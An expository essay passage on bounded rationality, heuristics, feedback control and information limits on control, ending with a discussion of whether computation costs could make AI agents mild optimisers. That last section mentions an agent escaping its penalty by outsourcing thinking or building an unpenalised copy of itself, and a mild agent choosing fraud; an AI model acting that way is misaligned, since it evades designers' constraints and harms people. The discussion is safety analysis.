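Simon's version seems more useful to an embedded agent, because the agent can carry it out. But it doesn't help much in deciding where to set the level, and the seller who holds out for £290,000 is satisficing too. Bounded optimality can be used to compare such rules by their average results, and the agent doesn't have to make the comparison itself.

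### Options that are better ignored

An agent may do better to rule out an option completely, even if that option is sometimes the best one. The economist Ronald Heiner gave a condition for this in 1983. Suppose that 20% of the mushrooms in a wood are safe. Eating a safe one gains 10 and eating a poisonous one loses 50. A picker correctly recognises 90% of the safe mushrooms, but also mistakes 10% of the poisonous ones for safe. For each mushroom found, the picker's average result is

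$$0.2\times0.9\times10-0.8\times0.1\times50=1.8-4.0=-2.2$$

A rule against eating wild mushrooms gives 0, so it does better.

Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the general condition. Let π be the probability that an action suits the situation, r the probability that the agent takes it when it does, and w the probability that the agent takes it when it doesn't. If the action gains g in the right situation and loses ℓ in the wrong one, the agent should keep it available only if πrg is greater than (1 − π)wℓ. Rearranging gives

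$$\frac{r}{w}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\ell}{g}$$

The left side is how reliably the agent uses the action, and the right side is how reliable the agent needs to be. For the mushroom picker, the left side is 9 and the right side is 20. To exceed 20 while still recognising 90% of the safe mushrooms, the picker would have to mistake fewer than 4.5% of the poisonous ones for safe.

The rule is consistent with maximising expected value. A picker who knew these error rates could calculate that a safe-looking mushroom has only a 69% chance of being safe, and would refuse to eat it. The rule leads to the same choice without the calculation, and it also protects an overconfident picker.

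Heiner concluded that uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable. As uncertainty grows, agents become less reliable, fewer actions meet his reliability condition, and agents fall back on fixed rules. Habits are more usually explained by stable surroundings. In a later paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois argues that both explanations can be true. Agents may follow rules in a stable world, adapt in a moderately changeable one, and return to rules when changes come faster than they can handle. But this pattern depends on how quickly reliability falls, and in some versions of the model agents start adapting again when uncertainty is greatest.

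### Simple rules and little data

Using more information can also make a forecast less reliable. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that simple rules can predict better than complex models even when gathering and processing information takes no time or effort. One such rule, take-the-best, can be used to judge which of two cities is larger from clues such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. A person checks the clues in order of how often each has been right, decides by the first one on which the cities differ, and ignores the rest. Another rule, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each city and gives them equal weight.

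Across 20 data sets, both rules predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression, a standard method that gives each clue the weight that best fits past cases. Take-the-best required looking up only 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

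Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answer changes from one sample of data to another. Suppose we want to estimate a town's average July temperature, and single measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The national average is 1 degree too high for this town, so using it gives a squared error of 1. The average of n independent measurements has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 16/n. The national average is more accurate when there are fewer than 16 measurements.

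Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, dispute the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. They prove that take-the-best and tallying give the same answers as Bayesian models with infinitely strong priors. When they tested models with weaker priors on the same 20 data sets, those between tallying and regression beat tallying on every set. The temperature example shows why an intermediate model can do better. With 16 measurements, the midpoint between their average and the national average has an expected squared error of 0.5, half that of either average alone.

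According to Parpart and colleagues, simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions happen to suit many environments. Those assumptions matter less with more data. On one set of house prices, a simple rule called take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

More recent results also suggest that prior knowledge matters more than simplicity. *FORESTLLM* (2026) tested a method that uses a language model's general knowledge to help build decision trees. With four training examples from a bank's customer data, the method scored 0.837 and simple logistic regression scored 0.585, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5. The language model may have seen this public data before, so the comparison probably overstates the method's advantage.

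Parpart and colleagues deliberately leave out the time and resources that computing takes, but an embedded agent can't ignore them. A simple rule can still be the best choice for an agent that has little time and doesn't know which prior would suit its environment. But a rule that uses little information isn't always quick. In the experiments in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, 2017), people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying and did worse with it under time pressure, until a different layout made the most useful clue easier to find.

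### Correcting errors instead of forecasting them

An agent can manage with a poor forecast if it can correct errors as they appear. Suppose a heater running at constant power keeps a room 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. Someone who wants the room at 20 degrees and expects 5 degrees outside will choose that power. If it is actually 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 15 degrees, too cold by the full 5-degree error in the forecast. A thermostat controlling a more powerful heater can switch it on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. The room then stays close to 20 degrees at either outdoor temperature, and nobody has to forecast the weather or predict who will leave a window open.

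Feedback means choosing each action based on the latest observation of the results. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how baseball players use it to catch a high ball. The player looks at the ball, starts running and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This takes him to where the ball comes down, although he never estimates its speed, its spin or the wind. But he doesn't know in advance where the ball will land, so he can't tell a teammate where to wait for it.

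An agent that relies on feedback still needs a short forecast. Musliner, Durfee and Shin point out that a system that acts on an observation is in effect predicting that nothing important will change before the action takes effect. If a room cools by 1.5 degrees an hour, a ten-minute-old thermostat reading is off by only a quarter of a degree, but a car at 50 km/h moves 14 metres in one second. Feedback also works only when the agent can correct its mistakes.

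### How much can a controller gain by observing?

In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what feedback can achieve. They measured disorder by entropy, the uncertainty about what state a system is in. If a controller C observes a system X and then acts on it once, the entropy it can remove satisfies

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\le\Delta H_{\text{open}}+I(X;C)$$

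where ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the controller and the system. Each bit observed therefore allows the controller to remove at most one more bit of disorder.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller that wants it down can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the entropy of the switch's position. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can always get the switch down, which reduces the entropy by one bit. If its view of the switch is wrong 10% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits and can get the switch down 90% of the time, which reduces the entropy by exactly 0.53 bits. A controller that could push the switch down from either position wouldn't need to look.

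The term ΔH_open needs care. Imagine a ball that is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One lever moves the ball from box 2 to box 1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Another lever moves it from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes half a bit of entropy. But a controller that observes whether the ball is in boxes 1 and 2 or in boxes 3 and 4 can always choose the lever that puts it in box 1, which removes two bits. One bit of observation therefore seems to remove an extra bit and a half of entropy.

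The bound still holds because, as Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains, ΔH_open is the most entropy that a lever could remove from any starting distribution. Here that maximum is one bit, which the first lever removes when the ball is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2 and can't be in the others.

The theorem also sets a minimum on how much an agent must observe to control a chaotic system. If every available action lets errors double at each step, the agent needs at least one bit of observation per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Control can take far fewer measurements than forecasting. To predict such a system ten steps ahead, an agent has to measure its starting state 1,024 times more finely than the forecast it wants. If it averages independent measurements, each with an error as large as the error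 allowed in the forecast, it needs about a million of them. To hold the system steady for ten steps, it only has to halve the error at each step, which takes four measurements per step, or 40 in all.

Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy. A faulty thermostat that held a room at exactly 40 degrees would remove as much disorder as one that held it at 20. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general measures of cost.

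### Keeping options open

Feedback works only while an agent still has useful actions left. Simon suggested that an agent could value each choice for both its immediate payoff and the position it leads to. To value a position exactly, the agent would have to predict everything that might follow from it. But a rough estimate is often enough, as when a chess player counts the pieces left on the board.

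Keeping an option open usually means giving something up. Suppose a train ticket costs £100, or £130 with a full refund if the traveller cancels. If the probability that she will have to cancel is q, the refundable ticket costs £130 × (1 − q) on average, so it is cheaper when q is above 23%. If she knew when buying whether she would travel, she would never need the refundable ticket. The option is worth less to someone who uses it unreliably. If she forgets to claim half of her refunds, the refundable ticket is cheaper only when q is above 46%.

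Another way to prepare for uncertainty is to choose an action that works in most situations. In one of Langlois's examples, the world has three possible states. An action that matches the state yields 3 and one that doesn't yields nothing, but a general action yields 2 in every state. A farmer might face this choice between seeds that suit wet, average or dry years and a hardy seed that grows in all of them. If the farmer forecasts the year correctly with probability r, relying on the forecast yields 3r on average, so the hardy seed is better when r is below two thirds. Its harvest is a third smaller than a perfect forecaster would get.

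People seem to look for actions that depend less on prediction, even when nobody offers them. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which the options led to large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They were very reluctant to choose any of these options, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event.

### Making the surroundings easier to predict

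An agent can also change its surroundings so that it has less to predict. A pedestrian who uses a crossing with traffic lights no longer has to judge how fast a car is coming, only whether the cars have stopped. If the average wait is 30 seconds, someone who crosses four times a day spends about 12 hours a year waiting. The lights also make drivers wait and cost money.

People can make one another more predictable by agreeing on a rule. If two drivers met on a road with no rule and each chose left or right at random, their choices would clash half the time. If everyone drives on the right, neither driver has to predict the other. Langlois points out that such a convention restricts each driver's own behaviour as well as everyone else's. It can also be expensive to change. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, it had to move road signs, rebuild junctions and convert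 or replace buses.

Courts that follow precedent have a similar effect, because people can better predict the legal consequences of their actions. But a court may then have to repeat a bad decision. Langlois and Miceli add that predictable surroundings allow people to choose specialised actions, which bring better results than general ones. A farmer with reliable irrigation can plant the seed that yields most with plenty of water, but will lose more than a farmer with hardy seed if the irrigation fails.

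### Does the cost of thinking keep an agent mild?

Even an agent that wants the best possible outcome has a reason to stop searching for better strategies, because searching uses time and energy. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post, asks whether designers could use this to make AI systems safer. Designers can rarely describe exactly what they want, and the harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a strategy that fits the description very well but isn't what they meant. The post therefore considers penalising an agent for the computation it uses, which might lead it to settle for a reasonably good strategy, behaviour known as mild optimisation.

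The post illustrates the idea with a machine that sells tickets for c each. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the player can stop at any time and collect the value of the best one. If the best so far is m, the next ticket beats it with probability 1 − m, and by (1 − m)/2 on average. Another ticket is therefore worth buying only if (1 − m)²/2 is greater than c, so the player should stop once

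$$m\ge1-\sqrt{2c}$$

| Cost per ticket | Value at which to stop | Average number of tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 |

The player maximises expected winnings but behaves like a satisficer. If each ticket stands for a strategy, and its price stands for the computation needed to evaluate that strategy, then an agent that counts that computation against its winnings will stop searching when it finds a strategy that is good enough.

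An agent might escape the penalty by having another machine do its thinking, or by building a copy of itself without the penalty, as a commenter suggested. The author replies in the post that an agent that searches only a little is less likely to find such a trick. But once the agent finds one, the penalty no longer restrains it. If the chance of finding one were 1% at each decision, the chance of having found one would be 63% after 100 decisions and over 99% after 500. The author calls the arguments rough and exploratory and doesn't expect a straightforward version to work.

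The cost of computing does seem to limit how much an agent searches, but only weakly. As the table shows, the agent can examine ten times as many strategies each time that cost falls by a factor of 100. Multiplying the prize by 100 has the same effect. The agent therefore searches most when the prize is largest, which may be when a badly described goal would do the most harm. Designers could compensate by raising the penalty for computing, but the agent would then also do worse at the tasks they want it to do.

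A penalty on thinking also doesn't limit searches that someone else has already done. A long training process can give an agent an extreme strategy that it then carries out with hardly any thought. The paper lists the computation used in training as a question for further work.

The effort that thinking takes doesn't affect which aims an agent pursues either. The number on a ticket can stand for anything the agent values, and the same stopping rule applies. A mild agent takes the first strategy that is good enough by its own standard. If it wants only money, and fraud is the easiest way to get enough, it may well choose fraud.
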